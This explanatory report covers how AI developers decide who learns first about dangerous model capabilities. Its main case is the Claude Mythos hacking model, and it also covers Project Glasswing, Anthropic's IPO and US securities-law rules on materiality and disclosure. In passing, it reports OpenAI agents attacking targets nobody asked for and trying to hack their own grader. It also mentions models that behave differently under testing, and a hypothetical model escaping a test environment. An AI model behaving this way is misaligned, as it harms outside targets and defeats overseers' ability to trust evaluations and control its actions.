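# Who should learn about dangerous AI capabilities first: investors, regulators or the public

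## Who can know what an unreleased AI model can do

Companies that build large AI models learn what a new model can do before anyone else, usually by weeks and sometimes by months. Much of that knowledge is only of commercial interest, but some of it concerns dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause large-scale harm if someone misused the model or the company lost control of it. Examples include finding and exploiting software flaws and helping to make biological weapons. Dangerous capabilities appear first in frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI are among the companies that build frontier models.

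A developer that finds a dangerous capability has to decide whom to tell and when. A government may want to prepare defences, a software company to fix its products, and an investor to trade shares. The public bears much of the risk but usually hears last. In what order should these groups learn of the capability, and does the order depend on the kind of danger?

Who should be warned first may depend on the capability. If a model can break into computers, early warning helps the people who can fix those computers, and they need it before attackers get a model as good. Fewer people can do anything comparable with a warning about biological weapons, and the details may help someone planning an attack. A model that escapes its developer's control can do harm before release, so a duty to warn people at release would come too late.

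### From training to release

Developers have to find out what a model can do after training it, because its abilities aren't programmed line by line. Training adjusts billions of numerical settings until the model predicts text well, then adjusts them further until its answers and actions score well on set tasks. Developers get some idea of the model's abilities earlier, by making rough forecasts from smaller models built the same way and testing saved copies during training. At this stage the knowledge is approximate, and only a few researchers have it.

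Developers can learn more precisely what an unreleased model can do by testing it internally. To test hacking, they tell the model to break into practice systems. For biology, they may ask it questions that specialists find hard, or compare what novices can do with and without its help. Some developers also set capability levels in advance at which they promise to examine the model more closely or add safeguards. A low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a high score is that it has one, because testers may have missed the instructions or tools that bring the ability out, and a model can behave differently when it detects that it is being trained or tested.

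The developer may then use the model inside the company, which is called internal deployment, whether or not it later releases the model. Employees who use the model for real work see things that a short test would miss. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. A customer using a released model can't measure that. Most of the evidence is in the developer's own records and its engineers' observations.

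Outsiders can also learn about a capability by accident. Amodei describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others, was one of the victims, and it learned what the agents could do without OpenAI deciding to tell it.

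Before a general release, a developer may give selected customers a preview, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking. A general release opens the model to anyone who pays, or to everyone, and the developer normally publishes a report on its tests at the same time. People keep discovering capabilities after release, because millions of users try things the testers did not think of. A developer can also skip some of these stages and use a model internally for months, or indefinitely, without ever selling it.

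### Who learns at which stage

The table gives the usual pattern. Particular companies and models depart from it.

| Group | Earliest stage at which it can usually learn | What it usually gets |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Training | The model itself and the test results |
| Board | Internal tests | Reports from management |
| Evaluators | Internal deployment if they work inside the company, otherwise shortly before release | Access to the model, sometimes internal data |
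| Governments | Before release, where an agreement provides for it | Access to the model, or a briefing |
| Commercial partners | Preview | Access to the model under confidentiality |
| Investors | Any stage, if the company is private and chooses to tell them | A briefing |
| The public | Release | The published account, and then the product |

A company's staff are always the first to learn what an unreleased model can do, and they commonly own shares or options in the company. The board depends on what management reports to it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies and President Trump signed a voluntary accord in September 2026 that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

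Evaluators are public or private bodies outside the developer that test its models for dangerous capabilities. Their position changed in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and use its internal tools. Anthropic also wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate, which it could hardly require of its own staff. Amodei would have such teams examine the training process as well as the finished model, which would involve outsiders from the first stage. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a public evaluator in the US Commerce Department, tests frontier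 models under agreements with developers.

Investors have no fixed place in the sequence, because what a company may tell them early depends on its legal status. The last part below covers this.

The groups also overlap. Microsoft is a shareholder in OpenAI, its commercial partner and a developer itself, and Google has invested in Anthropic while competing with it. So a fact that a developer shares with a partner for technical reasons may also reach an investor. News about a private developer can move other companies' share prices too. Shares in SoftBank, a listed Japanese group that expected to hold about $65 billion of OpenAI, fell by as much as 13% after reports that OpenAI might delay its listing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to hold out for $1tn*.

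### Hearing about a capability, seeing the results, using the model

How much outsiders can know about an unreleased model depends on what the developer shares. If the developer only describes a capability, such as finding serious software flaws cheaply, outsiders have little more than the developer's word. Test results show a competent reader which tasks the model solved, how often, and against what comparison, though the reader still depends on the developer's choice of tests. With access to the model, outsiders can run their own tests and look for things the developer missed or preferred not to look for.

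Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access to a model, EconoTimes reported. A government office that gets a model for a week but has nobody who can test it for biological risks may know less than a specialist who has read a good set of results.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted risk report that covered, among other things, the danger from AI that automates AI research. METR received a private version, along with a large amount of other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, sixteen weeks after 15 July.

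On the same day, METR published the results of its own inquiry inside the company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR stated its broadest conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings relied on the redacted material, so readers at least know that something important is missing. But they cannot evaluate it themselves. This matters because much of the hidden evidence allowed several interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to read it.

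Anthropic set the price of its shares thirteen days later. A buyer who had read METR's work carefully would have known its conclusion about the risk but seen only a small part of the evidence for it.

Anthropic gives two reasons for not publishing everything that bears on safety. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power or training. The risk of misuse is a reason to keep information from the public but share it with people who can defend against that misuse. Commercial sensitivity is a reason to keep information from rivals, but this is often the information investors most want. When a developer cites both reasons together, outsiders can't easily tell which one explains a particular omission.

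*Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission in his September essay that, although Anthropic's published reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A developer also makes that choice when it privately briefs a minister or a fund manager, who usually has no outside evaluator such as METR to point out what was omitted.

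### Private, preparing an offering, listed

US law treats a developer differently according to how it sells its shares.

A private company chooses which investors to sell its shares to, and it publishes no quarterly accounts. It may tell one investor about an unreleased model, usually under a confidentiality agreement, and tell another nothing, but it must not deceive anyone who buys its shares.

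A company preparing a public offering files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The statement describes the company's business, finances and risks. The SEC's staff can review a draft in confidence, but the company must publish the statement before it markets the shares to the public. In the meantime, the law limits what the company may say about the offering. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced in two short paragraphs that it had submitted a draft, that this gave it the option to go public after the SEC's review, and that it had not yet set a price or a number of shares.

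Talks with large investors can continue in this period. In October 2026, the month before Anthropic's listing, its chief financial officer and other executives briefed major investors at the company's headquarters on its latest financial results, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO*. The executives wanted to calm worries about slower revenue growth in the third quarter. The account concerns the company's finances, not its models' abilities, but a large investor could ask about those abilities at a meeting like this.

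A listed company, whose shares anyone can trade on an exchange, must report to the public regularly. Regulation FD, a US rule adopted in 2000, also bars it from most selective disclosure, which means giving inside information to some investors or market professionals before the public has it. Inside information is anything the company has not made public that a reasonable investor would probably consider important.

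Microsoft has been subject to public-company rules since 1986, and Google, now part of Alphabet, since 2004. AI models are one of several businesses at each company.

xAI reached the stock market through its owner. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, listed in June 2026 and raised $85 billion, and its valuation climbed to $1.8 trillion before dropping quickly, as Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, recounts. PitchBook (2026), a firm that researches private companies for investors, put xAI's share of the group at $250 billion. Anyone who wants to invest in xAI's models on the exchange has to buy the rockets as well.

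Anthropic went through all three conditions in less than six months. It was private when it filed its draft on 1 June, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq under the ticker ANT on 19 November. Scripps News (2026) called the offering the biggest public stock offering ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reported that the company had set aside up to 20% of the shares for retail investors, members of the public who buy for themselves. In May, Anthropic could have described an unreleased model to one large shareholder without telling the others. Regulation FD now governs such disclosures. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that this could lead some investors to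 value the shares lower.

OpenAI is somewhere between the first condition and the second. It confidentially filed draft IPO paperwork with the SEC on 8 June, a week after Anthropic, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). The Next Web, citing CNBC, reported that by the end of that month OpenAI had held no meetings with investors about an offering and had set no date. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026. He told *Fortune* that it would be a bad moment "given everything happening with safety" and that he was happy to do the safety work "as a private company", as quoted in Berkowitz and Phifer's *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (2026). On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, Altman repeated that OpenAI meant to list at some point and again gave no timetable, according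 to the latest report on the filing, *Anthropic上市前夕 奥特曼重申OpenAI上市计划 此前曾因安全考量暂缓* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网.

It is hard to say how much of OpenAI's IPO delay is about safety. Altman had also told staff that progress on self-improving AI might be a good reason to stay private for a time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering* casts doubt on that explanation, pointing to Anthropic's stronger growth and OpenAI's heavy spending. PitchBook traces the argument inside the company back to October 2025, well before the alarms of the following summer. By the spring, the finance chief was arguing for waiting because of spending commitments and the burden of reporting as a public company.

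OpenAI is still selling shares privately. 东方财富网 reports that by mid-November OpenAI had closed about the first $11 billion of a new round, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and was pressing investors to commit before Anthropic's listing, partly because the two companies were courting similar investors. An investor in that round can ask what the next model will be able to do. OpenAI is free to answer, and Regulation FD does not require it to tell anyone else.

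## Who heard first about Claude Mythos

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic was still private, and it had a lot it could choose to tell investors. Claude Mythos could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them with little human help. The public record shows fairly well who learned of this and when, although some details come from unnamed sources and others are inferred from dates.

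In the table, "documented" means Anthropic published or confirmed the fact, "reported" means it comes from journalists' sources or leaked files, and "inferred" means it follows from other dates.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they got | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 24 February | Researchers training the model | Early signs of strong general abilities | Documented |
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff | Use of an early version | Documented |
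| Before 26 March | Some future Glasswing partners | Use of the model | Inferred |
| By 26 March | Early-access customers | Use of the model | Documented |
| 26 March | Readers of *Fortune* | The warning in a leaked draft | Documented |
| By 29 March | Senior US officials | Private warnings | Reported; Anthropic later confirmed briefings, without dates |
| Before 7 April | METR, the research group Epoch AI and government testers | Access for testing | Documented |
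| 7 April | Heads of large US banks | A warning from the Treasury and the Federal Reserve | Reported |
| 7 April | The public | Test results and the plan for restricted access | Documented |
| Unknown | Guests of a retreat for chief executives | A promised look at unreleased Claude abilities | Reported as a plan; no mention of Mythos |
| Unknown | Investors, as investors | Unknown | No record of a briefing |

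### Staff, customers and the leak

The researchers who trained the model had the first hints. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's published account of its tests, early signs in training pointed to very strong general abilities. Anthropic was worried enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours checking an early version before most staff could use it. It wanted some assurance that the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems. Widespread internal use began on 24 February. The system card gives no date for the discovery of the hacking ability, but Anthropic had described it in a draft announcement by late March.

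Some customers also had the model by 26 March, when Anthropic confirmed that "early access customers" were trying it but did not name them. On 7 April it announced a restricted release, Project Glasswing, and wrote that many of its partners in the project had already used the model for several weeks. That was only twelve days later, so some of those partners very probably had Mythos before the public had heard of it.

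The public learned about Claude Mythos by accident. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that Anthropic's blog software made every uploaded file public unless somebody changed a setting, which left close to 3,000 unpublished files open to anyone who knew how to request them. Two security researchers, Roy Paz and Alexandre Pauwels, examined the material. *Fortune* told Anthropic about the exposure on Thursday 26 March, and the company ended public access to the files. Other people may have read them earlier and kept quiet.

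One of the files, a draft announcement, described Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and warned of a coming wave of models that would find and exploit flaws faster than defenders could respond. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, under the draft's release plan, organisations would get early access so that they could strengthen their software before such attacks became common.

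The same files included a programme for a two-day retreat at an 18th-century manor in the English countryside. Anthropic had invited the heads of large European companies, who were to "experience unreleased Claude capabilities", and Amodei was to attend. Nothing else in the record comes closer to a private showing for wealthy and influential people. But the programme didn't mention Mythos or hacking, and the guests were invited as possible customers. Anthropic told *Fortune* that the retreat was part of a series of such events over the previous year.

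### What the leak did to share prices

*Fortune* published late in the evening in New York, after US markets had closed. By 15:15 GMT the next day, less than two hours into regular trading, shares in five cybersecurity companies had fallen, according to Hargreaves Lansdown, a British investment platform: CrowdStrike by 5.4%, Palo Alto Networks by 5.5%, Zscaler by 5.6%, Netskope by 6.3% and Tenable by 8.3%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, added SentinelOne and Okta to the list and put the falls at between 5% and 11%.

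Investors feared that customers would buy fewer traditional security products if AI could do the same work. The same worry had surfaced in February, when Anthropic launched a tool that checks code for security flaws. The figures also include that day's wider market movements, so they are an upper estimate of the leak's effect only if other shares were falling too. Analysts at the bank Berenberg expected only incremental advances and noted that Claude could already find flaws in code.

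Still, a few leaked paragraphs about a private company's unreleased model seem to have lowered the share prices of several listed companies. Someone who had known of the model a week earlier could have profited by betting against those shares. Two of the affected companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, were among the partners Anthropic announced twelve days after the leak. They may already have been using Mythos when their shares fell, though Anthropic has not said which partners had it by then. This report later discusses whether partners may trade.

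### Officials and banks

On 29 March Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning top government officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. The report doesn't date the first warnings, so officials may have heard before or after *Fortune*'s readers. An Anthropic official later confirmed to The Hill that the company had briefed senior people across the government before the model's external release. The order is still unclear, because early-access customers already had the model in March, and "release" could mean that date or a later one.

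Some US agencies got access to Mythos sooner than others. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) cited a company official as saying that Anthropic had briefed CISA, the US agency for civilian cyber defence, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI. Although CISA had heard about the capability early, it still could not use the model two weeks after the launch. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CAISI was testing the model and that the National Security Agency was using it, even though the Defense Department, which oversees that agency, had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Treasury was still negotiating for access. CISA, which advises power companies and hospitals on threats, had also lost more than a third of its staff.

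Most of the banks heard about Mythos from the government. On Tuesday 7 April the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called in the heads of the largest US banks to warn them about Mythos and similar models. RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks*, which carries a Reuters report, lists the chiefs of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs as attending. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend. His bank was the only one among Anthropic's launch partners, so it could work with the model its competitors were being warned about. One of Reuters' sources also said that Anthropic had briefed "key industry stakeholders" before the release. The source did not explain the phrase, which could cover banks, software companies or shareholders.

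### Project Glasswing

Anthropic published the system card on 7 April and announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners that could use it: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

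The partners could use the model only for cybersecurity, mainly to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic monitored them for misuse but did not block requests automatically, since defenders often need to write an attack to test a repair. It offered up to $100 million in free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) for input and $125 for output. The partners agreed to share what they learned with one another as far as they could. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

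Anthropic withheld the details of unrepaired flaws. For these it published a cryptographic hash, a short code that reveals nothing by itself but would later prove that Anthropic had known the details on that date. One of the flaws already repaired had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. By then the first group had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The hospitals and water companies in the second group, or their software suppliers, had waited about eight weeks longer than Apple and Google.

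### Did investors hear first?

Anthropic's funding round of early 2026 came too soon for its investors to have heard much about Mythos. The company completed the round on 12 February, raising $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026). Anthropic's wider staff got the model twelve days later. The researchers training it may already have seen signs of its strength, and Anthropic could have told investors about them in confidence. No public record shows that it did, but this is only weak evidence that it didn't, because a confidential briefing would leave no public trace.

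The case that shareholders knew early is stronger for those that were also launch partners. At least four of the eleven launch partners held stakes in Anthropic: Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Microsoft had committed $5 billion and Nvidia $10 billion in late 2025, and both joined the February round. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) put Google's holding at roughly 14% and Amazon's in the mid-to-high teens. At the listing in November, Google held 13.4% and Amazon 14.6%, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Broadcom, another launch partner, bought shares in a private placement at the time of the listing, long after Mythos had become public knowledge.

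Amazon and Google also put in new money that spring. Amazon invested another $5 billion after the end of March and could invest up to $20 billion more. In April Google committed $10 billion immediately and up to $30 billion more if milestones were met. Mythos's existence was public knowledge by then, but these two investors could also test it. There is no record of whether the engineers who tested it spoke to the people who decided on the investments, but they at least worked at the same company. Other investors had to rely on Anthropic's published results.

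Anthropic acknowledges the overlap in the prospectus for its listing, which names Amazon, Google and Microsoft as investors, customers, distributors and competitors at the same time, and warns of conflicts of interest that are hard to foresee. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting shares as mainly "strategic business partners". Shareholders can also take concerns to the government. In June, a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, set off the events that led to US restrictions on Anthropic's models, according to Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026).

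The first shareholders to know about Mythos were Anthropic's own staff. Some other shareholders also had early access, as partners with software to defend. Nothing shows that Anthropic told investors before its staff or early customers, or that it briefed a purely financial investor, such as a pension fund or a venture capital firm, before the leak.

The evidence that Anthropic told investors something before the public is firmer for 2023. TechCrunch obtained a document that the company was showing to prospective investors and described it that April in *Anthropic's $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI*. Anthropic planned a model, provisionally called Claude-Next, that would be ten times more capable than the strongest AI of the day and cost about a billion dollars over 18 months. It told investors that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that it expected the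 companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 to get too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

At that point, the public could use the first version of Claude, released in March 2023, and read Anthropic's general warnings that AI might advance very fast. It had not seen the plan or the prediction about who would win. But unlike with Mythos, Anthropic had no test results to share, because it was describing a model it hoped to build. Investors were getting a forecast, and it was more about commercial power than danger.

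### Careful release or publicity

Anthropic submitted its draft registration statement on 1 June, eight weeks after it announced Mythos. In March, The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) had predicted that Anthropic and OpenAI would time their strongest models to suit their planned listings. Fortune (2026) reported that some analysts dismissed such limited releases as mostly marketing, though most agreed that AI hacking had become dangerous.

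The release was good for business. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, quotes Paulo Shakarian, a professor of AI at Syracuse University, who called it responsible and also very good brand-building, because chief security officers like a supplier that works with them on new threats. The article also quotes Richard Whaling, a researcher at a security start-up, who shared the worry about misuse but suspected that Anthropic also lacked the chips to offer Mythos widely. The leaked draft supports his suspicion, since in it Anthropic called the model very expensive to run and said it was working to make it much more efficient before any general release.

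By early June Anthropic's valuation had risen from $380 billion to $965 billion. Sales were also rising steeply, so it would be rash to attribute much of the increase to Mythos. Nolan put annualised revenue at $30 billion in April, after it grew 58% in March alone, when few customers had the model.

Defenders of the release can point first to the outside testers' results in the system card. Mythos completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, which no earlier frontier model had done. However, it failed on a simulated industrial control system and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (a sealed environment for running untrusted programs). The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself. On the day of the launch, Simon Willison, an independent software developer, judged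 the restriction necessary in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026).

Anthropic's own tests had similar results. In one, Anthropic gave its models crashes that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in Firefox 147, and told them to turn these into working attacks. Mythos did so reliably and could exploit four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably. The test left out some of the browser's usual defences, so it doesn't show that Mythos could have broken into a real user's computer. But this test and the outside results together make it hard to argue that Anthropic invented the danger, since criminals would most want help turning known flaws into working attacks.

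Even if the danger was real, it may not have been Anthropic's only motive for restricting the model. Anthropic's safety policy did not require the restriction, according to a footnote in the system card, so the company chose it. That choice suited a company that was short of chips and keen to win over security chiefs. OpenAI was preparing a similar restricted release, according to Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing*, which is about as consistent with a shared fear of misuse as with a shared sales strategy.

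Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who read Anthropic's prospectus closely, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, so as to sound like a normal business. One would expect the prospectus to emphasize the danger if Anthropic had meant to sell shares by advertising it. Amodei was more open about the danger elsewhere. Five days before Anthropic made the filing public, Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reported that Amodei had defended the company's record by pointing out that it held Mythos back for four months.

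## What a developer must tell investors about a dangerous capability

Before Anthropic sold shares to the public, its lawyers had to decide how much of what the company knew about its models to put in the prospectus. US securities law applies the same rules to dangerous capabilities as to a failed drug trial or a lost customer. Lawyers first check whether the information is material.

### What counts as material

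The definition of a material fact comes from *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a shareholder vote. National Industries had bought 34% of TSC, and TSC's board then proposed to sell everything TSC owned to National. A shareholder complained that the document for voters left out facts about how far National already controlled TSC. The Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would matter to a reasonable shareholder deciding how to vote. The lower court had asked only whether it might matter. The justices thought that standard was too low, because managers who feared lawsuits would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information".

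Courts now apply the same definition to decisions about buying and selling shares. They also phrase it as a requirement that the fact significantly alter the "total mix" of available information, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Lines Materiality Test*.

Many facts about an unreleased model matter to investors only because of something that may never happen, such as a ban or an accident. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a more ordinary uncertain event, a merger. Basic, a manufacturer, had been in contact with another company, Combustion Engineering, since September 1976. In 1977 and 1978 Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger. In December 1978 its board endorsed an offer of $46 a share, and people who had sold their shares after the first denial sued.

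Basic argued that merger talks could not be material until the two sides had agreed on price and structure. The Court rejected this. Materiality depends on a balance between "the indicated probability that the event will occur" and its expected magnitude, "in light of the totality of the company activity". NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* describes the balance as a multiplication:

expected effect = probability × magnitude

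Judges don't calculate a product and compare it with a fixed threshold, but the formula is a good first approximation.

The Court also treated materiality and secrecy as separate questions. A company may have excellent reasons to keep merger talks confidential, but those reasons bear on whether it has a duty to speak and don't make the talks less important to investors. Similarly, the developer of a model that can help someone make a biological weapon may be right to keep the details secret, but it can't argue that the capability is immaterial because disclosing it would be dangerous.

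Early evidence can be material even when it is weak. Matrixx Initiatives sold a cold remedy, Zicam, and failed to disclose reports of a possible link to loss of smell. It argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant. In 2011 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that bright-line test in *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*. Doctors and regulators often act on weaker evidence, so investors might reasonably do so too. Courts must consider the "source, content, and context" of the reports, as the law firm Faegre Baker Daniels explains in *Supreme Court Decides Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*.

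Suppose a model breaks out of a test environment in two runs out of fifty, and the engineers can't agree on why. Under *Matrixx*, the developer could not dismiss this because two is a small number, but it also would not have to report every odd result. According to Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Bright Line Test for Materiality*, a large part of the case against Matrixx was that it had issued a press release suggesting that studies had cleared Zicam, when it had run no studies on loss of smell.

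### A $45 billion loss and a $100 million one

Two invented examples show how the formula applies to a dangerous capability. In the first, a company is worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was at its listing. Its new model is so good at hacking that there is a 30% chance the company will have to withhold it, which would cut the company's value by 10%.

0.30 × 0.10 × $1.5 trillion = $45 billion

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. At that rate, $45 billion is about eight months of sales, which is enough that an investor would want to know about it.

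In the second example, the company releases a model that adds 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe costing the world $1 trillion.

0.0001 × $1 trillion = $100 million a year

Anthropic took in that much roughly every thirteen hours. Also, most of the loss would fall on people who own no shares in the company. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so even if the catastrophe destroyed the company, their expected loss would be $150 million a year, or 0.01% of the company's value. A lawyer could reasonably conclude that the added risk is not material.

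The numbers are arbitrary, and the first example could easily have the opposite outcome. Anthropic withheld a model in April, and its valuation rose. Nolan called the decision unusual for a company preparing to sell shares but thought it could benefit the company. The second example leaves out indirect effects. If the capability became known, regulators might restrict the model or customers might leave, and the chance of that could be material even though the chance of the catastrophe was not. Some shareholders, such as large pension funds, invest across the whole economy and would bear part of the trillion-dollar loss through their other holdings. But *Basic* measures magnitude against the company's own activity, so that loss is hard to count.

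Investors can therefore learn about a danger from a company's filings when the danger threatens sales, brings lawsuits or might lead a government to intervene, but they learn little about how likely other people are to be hurt. If a filing doesn't mention a capability, that is no evidence that the capability is harmless.

### When a company has to speak

Under US law, even a material fact can usually stay secret, a principle that dates back to an 1817 case recounted by Langevoort (2025) in *The Moving Pieces of Corporate Disclosure*. A merchant named Organ learned that the War of 1812 had ended, which was bound to raise the price of tobacco, and bought a large quantity from Laidlaw without telling him. Chief Justice Marshall found no general duty to share such news. But Laidlaw had asked Organ whether there was any news, and Marshall sent that part of the case back for a closer look at how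 Organ had responded.

Modern companies likewise have no general duty to tell investors everything material. They may keep a secret indefinitely unless a specific rule requires them to disclose it or they say something that would be misleading without it.

| Occasion | What the company must give | When a dangerous capability would count |
|---|---|---|
| Selling shares to the public | A registration statement that includes the main risks | When it makes the shares a risky investment |
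| Annual report (Form 10-K) and three quarterly reports (Form 10-Q) | Risk factors, and known trends likely to affect results | When it is reasonably likely to affect revenue or income |
| Certain events (Form 8-K) | A report, usually within four business days | Only through its effects, for example a material cyberattack on the company |
| Any statement to investors | The truth, without misleading gaps | When leaving it out would mislead |

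A listed company that discovers a problem between quarterly reports may have up to 90 days before it must report it. Developers often have a model for no longer than that before releasing it, so the public might see the model before the filing. The rules on selective disclosure and insider trading, covered in the next two sections, can also force a company to publish something or stop its insiders from trading.

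The SEC's main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, makes it unlawful for a company to omit a material fact if the omission makes what it did say misleading. In 2024 the Supreme Court considered whether saying nothing could also break this rule. The case concerned Macquarie Infrastructure, which owned terminals that stored a heavy fuel oil with about 3% sulphur. In 2016 a UN agency adopted a 0.5% limit for ships' fuel, to take effect by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, and its shares fell 41%.

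In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against investors, holding that they can sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over half-truths but not over pure omissions, even when another SEC rule required the company to speak. A pure omission means the company says nothing on a subject, while a half-truth is a true statement that leaves out a critical qualification. For example, someone selling land tells a half-truth if he mentions two planned roads near the property but not a third that might run through it.

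A developer that stays silent still takes some legal risk. The SEC can punish a company for leaving out required information, and buyers in a public offering have a separate right to sue. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, a company can be liable for a pure omission if its registration statement leaves out a required fact, as the law firm Patterson Belknap notes in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab*. Silence is therefore legally riskiest for a developer during a public offering.

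Langevoort thinks the Court drew the line in the wrong place. The SEC requires companies to list the important trends they know of. Readers naturally assume the list is complete, so a company that leaves out the worst trend deceives them in the same way as the land seller. Langevoort also worries that companies will learn to stay within the rule by careful wording.

Suppose a listed developer finds that its next model gives novices real help with a pathogen, and that it probably can't sell the model for a year. Keeping quiet about this is probably a pure omission if the developer has said nothing about the model, but if it has told investors that it expects a spring release, it has a half-truth to correct. The law thus gives developers some reason to say less about unreleased models, which works against efforts to make them more open.

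The pharmacy company Omnicare wrote that it believed its contracts complied with the law, although some of its lawyers allegedly had doubts. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that a sincere statement of belief can still mislead investors if the company leaves out serious internal concerns. It sent the case back to the lower courts to decide whether the lawyers' doubts were serious enough. AI companies often make similar statements. A developer that wrote "we believe our safeguards are adequate" would face the same problem if its safety staff disagreed and it left that out.

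In the other case, Facebook had warned that improper access to user data *could* harm the company. Investors alleged that it already knew data had leaked to the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with the investors two to one at an early stage. The dissenting judge thought no reasonable investor would read a warning as a promise that nothing had gone wrong yet. The Supreme Court heard the case in 2024 and then dismissed it without a decision, so the ruling stands in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, where Anthropic has its headquarters.

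### What Anthropic told investors

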